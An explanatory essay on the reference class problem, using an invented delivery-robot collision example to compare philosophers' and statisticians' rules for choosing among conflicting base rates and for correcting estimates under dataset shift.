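# Choosing reference classes when AI risk estimates rest on historical statistics

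## What a reference class is and why risk estimates depend on it

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The frequency of the outcome within the class, called the base rate, serves as the estimate. A life insurer prices a policy from the deaths among earlier customers of the same age, and a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a disease from how often people with the same gene develop it. A new case belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates usually differ, so the estimate depends on which class the estimator picks. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also face it when they estimate the risk of an action from records of past actions, and it is hardest in conditions that the records barely cover.

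### One trip, several risks

Suppose a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements is about to set off on a rainy night, and its planning software has to estimate the chance of a collision on the trip. The operator has records of its robots' earlier trips (all figures for this example are invented). Nine in ten of those trips took place by day, with 1 collision per 1,000 trips, and one in ten by night, with 5 per 1,000. The overall rate was therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 collisions per 1,000 trips. Only 40 trips took place on rainy nights, and none ended in a collision.

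Tonight's trip belongs to all three classes. Its estimated collision risk is 0.14% based on all trips, 0.5% based on night trips, and zero based on rainy night trips. All three figures are calculated correctly. The overall figure mostly describes daylight trips, and the night figure mixes wet nights with dry ones. The zero comes from the trips most like tonight's, but forty trips are too few to show that rain after dark makes collisions impossible. If rain made no difference and the true rate were 5 per 1,000, forty trips would still pass without a collision about 82% of the time (0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82).

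Direct inference is the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members. Thorn describes it this way in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. Let freq(T | R) be the share of class R that also belongs to the target class T, here the trips that end in a collision. If the case c is a member of R and freq(T | R) = r, we have reason to conclude that c belongs to T with probability r.

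The frequency of an outcome in a reference class is only a reason for a probability estimate, and a frequency from a more relevant class can override it. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, gives the example of Roland, a male Austrian. If 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, direct inference puts the probability that Roland smokes at 0.273. If we also learn that Roland is 32, and that 35.7% of male Austrians of that age smoke, the probability becomes 0.357. The estimate changes even though Roland has not, and the first percentage is still true of male Austrians. For Wallmann, the probability expresses what the reasoner does not know about Roland, rather than any randomness in the world.

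### Venn's and Reichenbach's problem

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In the usual textbook exercise, the class is given first. The reader is told that eight in ten men aged fifty live ten more years and that John Smith is fifty, then works out Smith's chances. Venn started instead with Smith and asked which statistics to apply to him. Smith is fifty, but he also has tuberculosis and was born in a northern climate. Every individual has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes", each of which places him in a further class, and nothing about Smith himself determines which class to use.

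Venn then gave a harder case, with imaginary statistics in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. Both statistics apply to a consumptive Englishman, but they support opposite decisions about whether he should go. Both could also be true whatever happens to people like him. Nearly all consumptive Englishmen might die in Madeira, with enough consumptives from other countries doing well to keep the second statistic true, or nearly all might recover. The robot's operator would face the same problem with one collision rate for night trips in all weathers and another for rainy trips at all hours, since neither class contains the other.

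Venn held that the tables support no conclusion about John Smith in particular. The "value" of his life is an average over a group of men in his circumstances, and it can differ depending on which of his circumstances define the group.

Hans Reichenbach named the reference class problem in 1949. In a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026), he says that anyone who wants the probability of a single future event must first put the event in a suitable class, and that it "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result". *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* separates two parts of Reichenbach's approach. The first is to set the degree of belief in an event equal to its frequency in the class. For example, if Eric has jaundice, the probability that he has hepatitis is the share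 of jaundice patients who have it. The second is how to choose among rival classes. Writers agree on the first part but not the second, although many later writers start from Reichenbach's preference for the most specific class with reliable statistics.

The reference class problem arises daily in medicine. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews evidence that valid predictive methods can assign the same person very different risks when they use different risk factors. *On Individual Risk* (2014) considers the chance that a man named Sam will die within twelve months. It accepts that death rates among people like Sam are extremely useful, but the number depends on which background variables define "like Sam", which makes it hard to regard as a risk belonging to Sam alone. Better sensors would not solve this problem for a robot,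 because they would add attributes and therefore more possible classes.

Höltgen thinks the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method that reduces a situation to a few features and turns those features into a number. These probabilities are useful when they are calibrated, meaning that over some set of cases they add up to the number of events that occur. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so users should pick one they can expect to be calibrated on the set that matters.

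That settles the question for some purposes. An operator budgeting for repairs over the next 10,000 trips, with the usual mix of day and night, can use the overall rate of 1.4 per 1,000 and expect about 14 collisions. But someone planning 1,000 night trips should expect 5 collisions, not the 1.4 that the overall rate gives. Höltgen's proposal usefully bases the choice of class on the purpose of the estimate, but an operator deciding about rainy nights still has only forty trips to go on. Höltgen also concedes that someone who makes only a few high-stakes decisions can hardly hope for calibration on so small a set.

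### What has to be fixed first

"The risk of a collision" becomes a definite quantity only once the estimator has chosen a reference class and specified the event, the unit of exposure, the time horizon and the action.

The collision rate could change severalfold depending on whether brushing against a hedge counts as a collision. Höltgen makes the same point about rain forecasts, where someone has to decide how much rain still counts as none and over what area to measure it. Such decisions rest partly on value judgements. The robot's operator has to define both "collision" and "rainy", since the reference class depends on what counts as rainy.

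Exposure is the amount of activity over which one counts events. Motor insurers measure it in car-years, according to a textbook chapter from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2001). A car-year is one car insured for twelve months, so a policy on three cars for six months comes to 1.5 car-years. The robot's records use trips as the unit. Per trip, night is five times as dangerous as day. If night trips were twice as long as day trips, night would be only two and a half times as dangerous per mile, and a planner that used the per-trip rate would overstate the risk of a short errand after dark.

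The horizon matters because small risks accumulate. At a rate of 5 collisions per 1,000 night trips, the chance of at least one collision over twenty trips is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, if the trips are independent.

The reference class also has to match the action being considered. The records describe trips that robots drove at certain speeds and along certain routes. Tonight the robot could go at half speed, take a longer route or wait until morning. Each option needs an estimate from its own reference class, because we can't identify the safest option from a single estimate for "the trip".

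Past decisions also shaped the records. If a dispatcher kept the robots indoors whenever it rained hard, the forty rainy trips all took place in drizzle. Such a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which someone uses the estimate is called a shift. Different kinds of shift call for different tests and corrections, and any of them can distort an estimate even when the name of its reference class seems to fit.

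### Resemblance against numbers

Widening a reference class adds more records, but they resemble the new case less closely. Venn saw that this trade-off governs the choice whenever one class lies inside another. He held that more specific statistics are always better, "if we could only get enough of them", but probability relies on the averages of large numbers, and many of a person's attributes are rare. So the statistician drops one attribute at a time until the class is large enough to trust, though each step makes its members less like the person in question.

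It is not obvious how large a reference class needs to be. Wallmann, who calls the difficulty the conflict of narrowness and precision, shows why by altering the example of Roland. Suppose the figure for all male Austrians is still exactly 27.3%, but we know only that between 20% and 50% of those aged 32 smoke. The second statistic covers people more like Roland but is much less precise. The narrowest possible class contains only the new case. It resembles the case perfectly, and its frequency, as Thorn notes, is either 0 or 1, but nobody can know which until the event has happened or failed to happen.

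The forty rainy night trips are not far from that end. All forty passed without a collision, but that would still happen about one time in twenty if the true rate were 72 collisions per 1,000 trips, more than fourteen times the rate for night trips in general. The forty trips are therefore compatible with rain being harmless and with rain making night trips many times more dangerous.

The night class has the opposite weakness. With 10,000 night trips on file, chance alone would leave the night rate uncertain by only about 1.4 per 1,000 in either direction. But that rate covers all nights, most of which may have been dry. More records of the same kind would reduce the chance error but not the mismatch. The number of records indicates only how large the chance error is likely to be, so a large database can make a poorly matched estimate look reliable.

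Using the broader class instead is not always acceptable either. Wallmann points out that in personalised medicine, the narrowest class with reliable statistics is often still too broad to help with a diagnosis.

### When an AI system makes the choice

For most of the subject's history, a person chose the reference class and had time to think about it. The insurance offices Venn described sorted buildings into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous risks, and anyone could read the categories and object to them. The planners in a fleet of delivery robots may need a new estimate at every kerb and crossing, which leaves no time for anyone to review the class behind each one. The robots then repeat a poor choice thousands of times before it shows up in the collision statistics.

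Some algorithms search for the reference class explicitly. *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) describes one that takes a single individual's attributes and looks for the population, among those the individual belongs to, that yields the most accurate simple predictor. In a special case, the algorithm must find a class that contains the individual and in which the outcome occurs with probability at least 1 − ε, and it must be right about this with probability at least 1 − δ. If the outcome is "no collision" and the class is chosen in advance, forty trips without a collision and a δ of 0.05 support an ε of about 0.07, the same weak bound as before. Searching through many candidate classes requires still more data, because some small class will have no collisions by luck. The paper also cites a proof by Juba and Li that no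 efficient algorithm can learn reference classes in general once the candidates include conjunctions, which are descriptions built with "and", such as "night and rain".

More often, nobody names a reference class. A model trained on the trip records estimates the probability of a collision from some features, perhaps the hour, route and speed. If rainfall is not an input, the model treats wet and dry nights alike, so its estimate for tonight is in effect based on night trips in all weather, though no engineer chose that class. Adding rainfall as an input helps only a little, because forty trips hardly constrain what the model learns about rain after dark. Höltgen notes that models can use the same features and data, reach the same average error, and still disagree about individual cases. Two planners with equal scores on the whole record could therefore give very different estimates for tonight.

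Checking an individual risk estimate against experience requires a reference class. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can observe an individual probability. People can observe the average outcome over a large reference class, and a model whose average prediction for that class disagrees with it must be wrong. Forty trips are too few for this test. A model that puts the risk on rainy nights at 5 collisions per 1,000 trips implies 0.2 collisions in forty trips, and one that puts it at 20 per 1,000 implies 0.8, so a count of zero refutes neither model.

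An AI system that acts on its risk estimates can also make the records behind them unreliable. Venn saw this happening to insurers. An office could safely charge consumptive Englishmen the average rate for all Englishmen until the consumptives read the tables, chose the heading with better terms and so changed the mix of customers on which the tables depended. In the robot example, the software itself makes the change. If it treats forty trips without an incident as showing that rainy nights carry no risk, it will send robots out on every wet night, including in storms for which the records contain no trips because the dispatcher had always kept the robots indoors.

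## Rules for choosing between classes that disagree

Philosophers, statisticians and legal scholars have proposed rules for deciding which reference class to use when several contain the same case. Some rules apply when one class contains another, as night trips contain rainy night trips. Others apply when two classes only partly overlap, as night trips and rainy trips do. The rules often lead to different estimates, which can vary by a factor of several hundred for rare events such as collisions.

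### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

Hans Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Williamson 2022, *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*). The estimator lists the classes that contain the case, drops those with too few records and takes the frequency in the narrowest one left. If two classes overlap, Reichenbach used the part they share, so a man of 21 with tuberculosis is grouped with other 21-year-olds who have it. If nobody has statistics for the shared part, he advised forming no judgement (Thorn, *Two Problems of Direct Inference*).

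Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how many cases are enough for reliable statistics. For the delivery robot on a rainy night, it gives 5 collisions per 1,000 trips if forty trips are too few, and zero if they are enough.

Most writers simply found the preference for narrow classes plausible, but Thorn argues for it in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. Suppose an estimator assigns the same probability v to every member of a class in which the true frequency is p. The average squared error is p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v², which equals p(1 − p) + (v − p)². Only the last term depends on v, so the error is smallest when v = p. In the example of Roland, giving the 32-year-olds the general rate of 27.3% instead of their own 35.7% adds 0.084², or about 0.007, to the average squared error. Thorn proves the general result for every proper scoring rule, meaning every measure of accuracy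 on which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they hold.

The theorem assumes that the estimator knows the frequencies exactly, but a frequency from a sample of n men has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For the 32-year-olds, this error falls below 0.007 only once the sample reaches 33 men, and with fewer the broad class does better on average. If the robot's true rate on rainy nights were 20 collisions per 1,000 trips, the operator would need 88 rainy night trips before their frequency did better on average than the general night rate. The number of records needed therefore depends on how far the narrow class differs from the broad one, which is what the estimator is trying to find out.

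Williamson objects that Reichenbach's rule clashes with standard Bayesian probability, in which all of a person's conditional beliefs come from one probability function. Suppose that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Cheesewright is 21. The rule gives a 0.17 probability that he will develop a cough if nobody knows whether he has tuberculosis, and 0.97 if he is known to have it. If he is known not to have it, the narrowest class with statistics is still all 21-year-olds, so the rule gives 0.17 again. These probabilities are consistent only if 0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s), where s is the probability that he has tuberculosis, so s must be zero.

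Williamson keeps direct inference and gives up the standard Bayesian framework. A practical alternative is to calculate the rate for the rest of the class. If 21-year-olds with tuberculosis cough more than average, the others must cough less, and someone who knows that 1% have the disease can calculate the others' rate, 16.2%. A program that looked up each query separately would not do this calculation. Given only the overall collision rate and the night rate, it would assign daytime trips the overall rate of 1.4 collisions per 1,000, although subtraction shows that the daytime rate is 1.

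Some narrow classes are useless however many records they contain. Thorn imagines a dachshund named Flint and a class containing Flint and all dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. This class is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and almost none of its members live to twelve, but it shouldn't lower our estimate of Flint's chance of reaching that age. Philosophers usually exclude such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, roughly those that support generalisation, without explaining which properties qualify. A programmer can restrict classes to features that exist before the outcome, which rules out this class but not one that lists the same dogs by name.

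### Salmon's homogeneous class

The philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no relevant feature divides it into parts with different frequencies. The estimator starts with a broad class, divides it by a feature that changes the frequency, keeps the part containing the case, and repeats until no further division changes the frequency.

Read literally, Reichenbach's rule can waste data that Salmon's rule keeps. Suppose tonight's robot is blue, and colour has no effect on collisions. Under Reichenbach's rule we would count only night trips by blue robots, if there were enough such trips, while under Salmon's we would count night trips by robots of every colour. The rules are otherwise similar because, as Thorn notes, a subclass with a different frequency is enough to show that the larger class is not homogeneous.

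*Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) offers a modern version of the same idea. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome, and the right class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. Franklin discusses Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips through Kennedy Airport in New York. The court estimated the amount from other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on a bridge, but it was reasonable to believe, even without data, that his job was unrelated to how much heroin he carried.

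A search for relevant features can show that a class is not homogeneous, but it can't easily confirm that one is homogeneous. The robot's forty uneventful trips provide little evidence about whether to split night trips into rainy and dry ones. Reliably detecting even a fourfold difference in risk would take several hundred trips. Until then, an operator who treats all night trips as one homogeneous class is assuming that rain doesn't affect the risk.

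### A vague figure for the narrower class

Wallmann's altered example of Roland shows the difference between the rules more clearly. In it, the statistic for all male Austrians is exactly 27.3%, but the statistic for those aged 32 is only a range of 20% to 50%. Reichenbach's rule gives 27.3% if the range is too vague to count as a reliable statistic.

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng (2001) replaced that judgement with two rules for intervals. Two intervals conflict if neither contains the other. The estimator uses the narrower class when the intervals conflict (the criterion of specificity) and the more precise figure when they don't (the criterion of precision). Since 27.3% lies between 20% and 50%, the two figures don't conflict, and Roland's probability of smoking is 0.273.

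Wallmann rejects this answer for two reasons, one of which is that it is unstable. If the broad figure were 20%, it would still lie within the range of 20% to 50%, and the answer would be exactly 20%. If it were 19%, it would fall just outside, and the answer would become the whole range. A risk planner built on these rules could change its route because of a trivial revision to the fleet's overall statistics.

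Wallmann also objects that the rules treat every value in the range alike. Such ranges usually come from samples, and values near the middle explain the sample better than those at the ends. Wallmann borrows an example in which 51% of the balls an urn company orders are red, but the proportion for its Taiwan division is between 1% and 52%. Someone draws a ball from a Taiwanese urn and wins a meal if they guess its colour correctly. Kyburg and Teng's rules put the chance of red at 0.51 and so favour guessing red, although black would be more likely at almost every value in the Taiwan division's range.

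Thorn proposes averaging over the possible frequencies in the narrow class. The estimator weights each frequency by the number of possible groups in the broad class that are the same size as the narrow class and have that frequency. For example, suppose a military company has 100 members, 25 of them non-commissioned officers (NCOs), and a command unit of ten. If either 20% or 30% of the unit are NCOs, the method gives a member of the unit a probability of about 0.25 of being an NCO.

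Wallmann found that, oddly, raising the higher of two possible values can lower the method's estimate. If the unit's share is either 20% or 40%, the answer is 0.266. If the higher value rises to 50%, the answer falls to 0.246, and at 60% it falls to 0.216. This happens because few of the possible groups of ten contain six NCOs, so the method gives the 60% possibility very little weight. In large populations, nearly every group has almost exactly the overall frequency, so for Roland the method would again return about 27.3%, even if the range ran from 20% to 100%.

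Wallmann argues that people choose classes because they expect them to differ, rather than arbitrarily, and smoking rates do vary with age, education and poverty. A subclass should therefore be compared with other subclasses that people actually use. Wallmann calls the spread of frequencies among these subclasses the natural distribution and uses it as the prior in a Bayesian calculation. The calculation multiplies the prior probability of each possible frequency by the probability of the sample given that frequency, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The estimate is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by the rescaled products.

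This calculation needs more than a range, so suppose the range came from a sample of 40 men aged 32, of whom 14 smoked. The sample frequency is 35%, with a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points either way. Suppose also that smoking rates in the usual subclasses average 27.3%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the prior is a beta distribution, a common choice for an unknown proportion, it is equivalent to adding 18.8 men to the sample, 5.1 of them smokers. The estimate is then (5.1 + 14)/(18.8 + 40), or 32.5%.

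This answer lies between the two sources and moves towards the sample as the sample grows. Actuaries' credibility weighting is a similar compromise. But the result depends on the spread of the prior. A standard deviation of 5 points would give 29.9%, and 15 points would give 33.7%. Wallmann suggests measuring the spread by surveying the subclasses that people use, but does not carry out the survey. The method still looks like the best of these when the narrow statistic is vague, because it uses all the data and small changes in the data produce small changes in the answer.

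### Two classes that overlap

Thorn gives the example of Robert, who lives in a block of flats. In the block, 60% of residents with south-facing flats own a car, and 40% of residents on the third floor do. Robert's flat is south-facing and on the third floor, but nobody has figures for that combination. Reichenbach would have gathered more data. Kyburg and Teng give the smallest interval that covers both frequencies, here 40% to 60%.

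Thorn gets a single number by building a new class out of pairs. Each pair consists of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and Thorn keeps only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself must be among them. Out of every 100 pairs, 24 consist of two owners (0.6 × 0.4) and 24 of two non-owners (0.4 × 0.6), so half of the matching pairs are owners and Robert's probability is 0.5. If the two frequencies are v and w, the general formula is

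vw / (vw + (1 − v)(1 − w)).

Thorn argues that the class of matching pairs is more specific than either original class and so takes priority over both. A referee pointed out that one could equally form triples, with two members from one class. With frequencies of 75% and 25%, pairs give a probability of 0.5, while triples that use the second class twice give 0.25. Thorn replies that even more specific classes restore the answer of 0.5, provided group size is limited, but admits knowing of no direct and compelling argument for such a limit.

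John Pollock's rule also uses u, the frequency of the outcome in the whole population. Pollock considered all the possible sets with the same three frequencies and showed that, in a very large population, almost all of them have nearly the same frequency in their common part. As Thorn restates it, that frequency is

vw(1 − u) / (u(1 − v − w) + vw).

The two formulas agree when u is one half but differ greatly for rare outcomes. The table shows their results for Robert and two other cases. One is an old puzzle that Franklin quotes, in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. The other is the robot's trip, assuming that rainy trips at all hours have 4 collisions per 1,000 and that the operator never logged the forty rainy night trips. The overall rates for car owners and millionaires are also assumptions.

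| Case | Rates in the two classes | Overall rate | Kyburg and Teng | Thorn | Pollock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert owns a car | 60% and 40% | 50% | 40% to 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Jones is a millionaire | 99% and 1% | 1% | 1% to 99% | 50% | 99% |
| The robot has a collision | 0.5% and 0.4% | 0.14% | 0.4% to 0.5% | 0.002% | 1.4% |

Thorn's formula gives an absurd result for the robot. Darkness and rain are each associated with more collisions than usual, but the formula rates a trip with both as seventy times safer than average. It treats a frequency of 50% as neutral, so anything lower counts as evidence against the outcome, and two low frequencies count as more evidence than one. This may be harmless for estimating car ownership, but a planner that used the formula for rare accidents would lower its estimate of the risk with each hazard it detected.

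Pollock's formula compares each class with the overall rate. The collision rate is 3.6 times the overall rate for night trips and 2.9 times for rainy trips, and the formula roughly multiplies the two factors. The answer is exactly right if darkness and rain occur independently, both among trips that end in a collision and among those that don't. It would be too low if rain were dangerous mainly because wet streets reflect headlights at night.

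Thorn criticizes Pollock's rule for making the answer depend on the frequency among all objects. Gun owners, for instance, are a tiny share of all objects, so the rule leads to extreme conclusions about who owns a gun. An operator can avoid this by using all trips as the comparison population. But choosing that population is another choice of reference class, and a fleet that operated mostly in heavy rain would have a different overall rate.

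### When counts settle the answer

Thorn points out that if the frequencies in two classes are both strictly between 0 and 1, they place no limit on the frequency in the classes' overlap. Counts can limit that frequency and sometimes determine it exactly.

Legal philosophers often discuss a case in which most of a crowd has not paid for entry. In Bolinger's version, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, 500 people watch an event for which the organisers sold only 25 tickets. On that evidence alone, the probability that a spectator named Alfred did not pay is 0.95, yet it seems wrong for a court to hold him liable.

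Some made-up figures can extend the case to overlapping classes. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only person who is both a former Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he paid is 1% based on the whole crowd, 90% based on the Scouts and 67% based on the Canadians. Kyburg and Teng's rule for overlapping classes gives a range of 67% to 90%, Thorn's formula gives 95% and Pollock's gives 99.9%.

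In fact Alfred certainly paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer must belong to both groups. Alfred is the only person who does. None of the three rules used all the counts, and Kyburg and Teng's interval even excludes the correct answer. (Thorn explicitly restricts the formula to cases without such information about the common part.)

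The same reasoning gives bounds for any two overlapping classes. Suppose t cases in the population have the outcome, a of them in one class and b in the other, and m cases belong to both classes. Of these m cases, at least a + b − t have the outcome, because otherwise the two classes together would contain more cases with the outcome than the population does. The number with the outcome is also at least m minus the number of cases without the outcome in whichever class has fewer of them. It can't exceed a, b or m. For Alfred, the lower bound is 9 + 2 − 10 = 1 and the upper bound is m = 1.

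A small change in the counts can overturn the conclusion. If eleven people had paid, Alfred could be both the only Scout and the only Canadian who didn't pay, and the bounds would run from 0 to 1. A program therefore has to check that both counts and the total come from the same crowd and use the same definition of paying.

For rare events the lower bound is usually zero, but the upper bound can help. Suppose the robots had 140 collisions in 100,000 trips. The operator's table by hour shows 50 collisions at night, and its table by weather shows 20 in rain. Neither table lists rainy nights separately, but at most 20 collisions can have happened on them. If the schedules show 4,000 rainy night trips, the collision rate on those trips is at most 5 per 1,000. With only 40 such trips, the bound would be 500 per 1,000, which is too high to be useful.

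### Choosing a class by model selection

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill may have to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers will compare her with women under fifty with no family history of cancer, and the defendant's lawyers will point out that she smokes. Cheng likens a class that is too narrow to a model that fits the noise in its data, and one that is too broad to a model that misses a real pattern. Cheng proposes that courts use statisticians' existing criteria for balancing these errors. The full argument is in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009).

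One such criterion is Akaike's, which scores a model as 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data and L is the probability it gives to the data. Lower scores are better. For the robots, suppose that 50 collisions occurred on 10,000 night trips and 90 on 90,000 day trips. Replacing the single overall rate with separate rates for day and night lowers −2 ln L by about 67 and adds a penalty of 2, so the split scores clearly better. A separate rate for the forty rainy nights lowers −2 ln L by only 0.4 more and adds another penalty of 2. Rainy nights therefore stay grouped with other nights, and the estimate is 5 collisions per 1,000 trips.

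This is a sensible answer, and the estimator didn't have to decide in advance how many records are enough. But it does not show that rain is harmless. The criterion would give rainy nights a separate rate only after two collisions in the forty trips, even though one would already mean a frequency of 25 per 1,000. It is designed to predict well on average and gives no extra weight to missing a danger, so it may suit house prices better than accidents.

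Cheng does not claim to find the best possible class. In court, each side proposes a class and the jury only has to decide which is better. A planner has no opposing sides to propose classes, so its designers must supply the candidates or let software search for them. According to *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, the criteria stop protecting against overfitting when people construct models after seeing the data, or consider very many models without a positive reason for each. An irrelevant feature in a large sample has about a 16% chance of passing Akaike's test, so a search through 100 irrelevant features would let in about 16.

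Franklin accepts that Cheng's approach is workable but doubts that the preference for simple models has a firm basis in theory. Some statisticians allow complex models as long as the predictions change smoothly from one case to the next. With such a model, the planner would estimate how risk changes with rainfall instead of deciding whether rainy nights form a separate class. It would give more weight to trips in similar weather, though someone would still have to decide what counts as similar.

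### Hájek's argument

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every informative account of probability faces a version of the reference class problem, not only those that define probability as frequency. Bolinger summarises how the argument applies to several accounts. If a probability is a frequency, or a physical tendency to produce an outcome, it is undefined until someone specifies the relevant class. Logical accounts treat probability as the support that evidence gives to a claim, so the probability changes with the body of evidence. The classical account counts equally possible cases, so someone must first divide up the possibilities.

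Some accounts of probability avoid the need to choose a reference class, including versions of the view that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. In Williamson's example, someone who learns that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough may, on a strictly subjective view, rationally hold any degree of belief that Cheesewright will. The view therefore doesn't help anyone estimate the risk.

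Hájek distinguishes two forms of the problem. The metaphysical problem is that a single event seems to have no probability of its own, only different probabilities relative to different classes. Hájek answers it by treating conditional probability as basic. The robot then has one probability of a collision given a night trip and another given a trip of any kind, and these do not contradict each other, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. The epistemological problem, which Hájek concedes remains, is to decide which of these probabilities should guide belief and action.

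Thorn replies that critics who treat the reference class problem as fatal to direct inference usually only describe it, and that Hájek's scepticism relies on peculiarities of Reichenbach's account. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes, because classes conflict, that all answers are equally good. Alfred's case has a correct answer, and some rules for the robot are plainly worse than others. But Thorn's reply doesn't remove the epistemological problem, since each of the better rules still needs an input that the data don't supply.

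Relabeling the estimate as a personal degree of belief does not help either. Devanesan (2023) makes this point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, arguing against Jonathan Fuller's proposal to treat probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief. A doctor would still have to decide which objective facts should constrain the belief, and that decision leads back to choosing a reference class.

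### What a machine could compute

A program could carry out most of these procedures in a fraction of a second. It could list every class that its recorded features define, calculate the frequency and margin of error in each, work out the bounds on their common parts and compare splits by Akaike's criterion. For the rainy night trip, it would find a frequency of zero in the narrowest class, 5 per 1,000 from model selection and, if it ignored the forty trips, 14 per 1,000 from Pollock's formula. Reporting all three would be more useful than reporting one, because the spread shows how much the estimate depends on the rule.

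The program could also test how easily new data would change each figure. Bolinger argues in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* that it is rational to treat a question as closed only if one's confidence is resilient, meaning that further evidence is unlikely to change it much, and the remaining doubt would not affect what one should do. A collision on the next rainy night would raise the frequency in the narrowest class from zero to 24 per 1,000 but leave the general night rate at about 5.1 per 1,000. The night rate is resilient, but it may still be the wrong figure to use for rainy nights.

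People still have to decide, before the calculation starts, which features to record, which population supplies the overall rate, how widely subclasses are likely to differ, and whether two hazards might make each other worse. On the last question, engineers who know how the robot's cameras perform on wet streets are a better guide than a formula. They would also need to know that the dispatcher had sent robots out only in drizzle, because all these rules assume that the recorded trips resemble future ones.

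## Testing whether the records fit the new conditions, and reweighting them

Suppose the operator of the delivery robots opens a service in a second city, where 60% of trips will take place at night. In the first city, 10% of trips were at night and the overall rate was 1.4 collisions per 1,000 trips. If the rates for day and night trips remain 1 and 5 per 1,000, the overall rate in the second city will be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 per 1,000. The operator can calculate this before any robot has driven there, but the answer is right only if the share of night trips is the only factor affecting collisions that has changed.

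### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the recorded features of a case, such as the time of day, and let Y be its outcome. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains, we can split their joint probability in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y).

Statisticians classify shifts by which factor changes. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases P(X) changes but the risk for each kind of case, P(Y | X), stays the same. The extra night trips in the second city are an example. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. If cyclists in the second city ride on the pavements after dark, night trips there might have 10 collisions per 1,000 instead of 5.

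In a label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of features given the outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. Diseases often fit this pattern because they cause their symptoms. Suppose 80% of patients with an infection have a fever, as do 10% of other patients. If the share of infected patients rises from 10% to 20%, the chance that a feverish patient is infected rises from 47% to 67%, even though the infection causes fever as often as before. A hospital that kept using the old frequency for feverish patients would underestimate their risk.

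Any kind of shift can change the overall frequency of the outcome, so a change in frequency doesn't prove that a label shift has happened. In the second city, covariate shift alone more than doubles the collision rate.

An estimator can detect a covariate shift without new outcome data by comparing the features of old and new cases. One common method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than chance on cases left out of its training, the mix of features has changed.

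Detecting a label shift without outcomes requires assuming that cases with a given outcome look the same as before. In the fever example, the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 24%. If the hospital assumes that 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients still have a fever, it can infer an infection rate of 20%. But the share would also rise to 24% if infections stayed at 10% and some other illness raised the fever rate among uninfected patients to about 18%.

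A concept shift can leave the features unchanged. The second city's trip log would look the same whether its night trips had 5 or 10 collisions per 1,000, so the operator has to wait for collisions to detect the difference. Over 2,000 night trips, we would expect 10 collisions at the old rate and 20 at the doubled rate. An alarm set to go off at 16 collisions would catch the doubling about 84% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), but three of the four need some outcomes from the new conditions.

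### Weighting old cases by how common they will be

If only the mix has changed, the old records can still give the new rate. Write r(x) for the collision risk of trips with features x, and p_old(x) and p_new(x) for the shares of such trips in the two cities. Then

new rate = Σ p_new(x) r(x) = Σ p_old(x) × [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × r(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the old trips in which each trip has weight w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x). We can estimate it by multiplying each recorded outcome by its weight and taking the mean. This is importance weighting, which Shimodaira introduced for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

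Suppose the first city's log holds 10,000 trips: 9,000 by day with 9 collisions and 1,000 by night with 5. Each day trip gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each night trip a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weighted rate is (9 × 0.44 + 5 × 6)/10,000, which is again 3.4 per 1,000.

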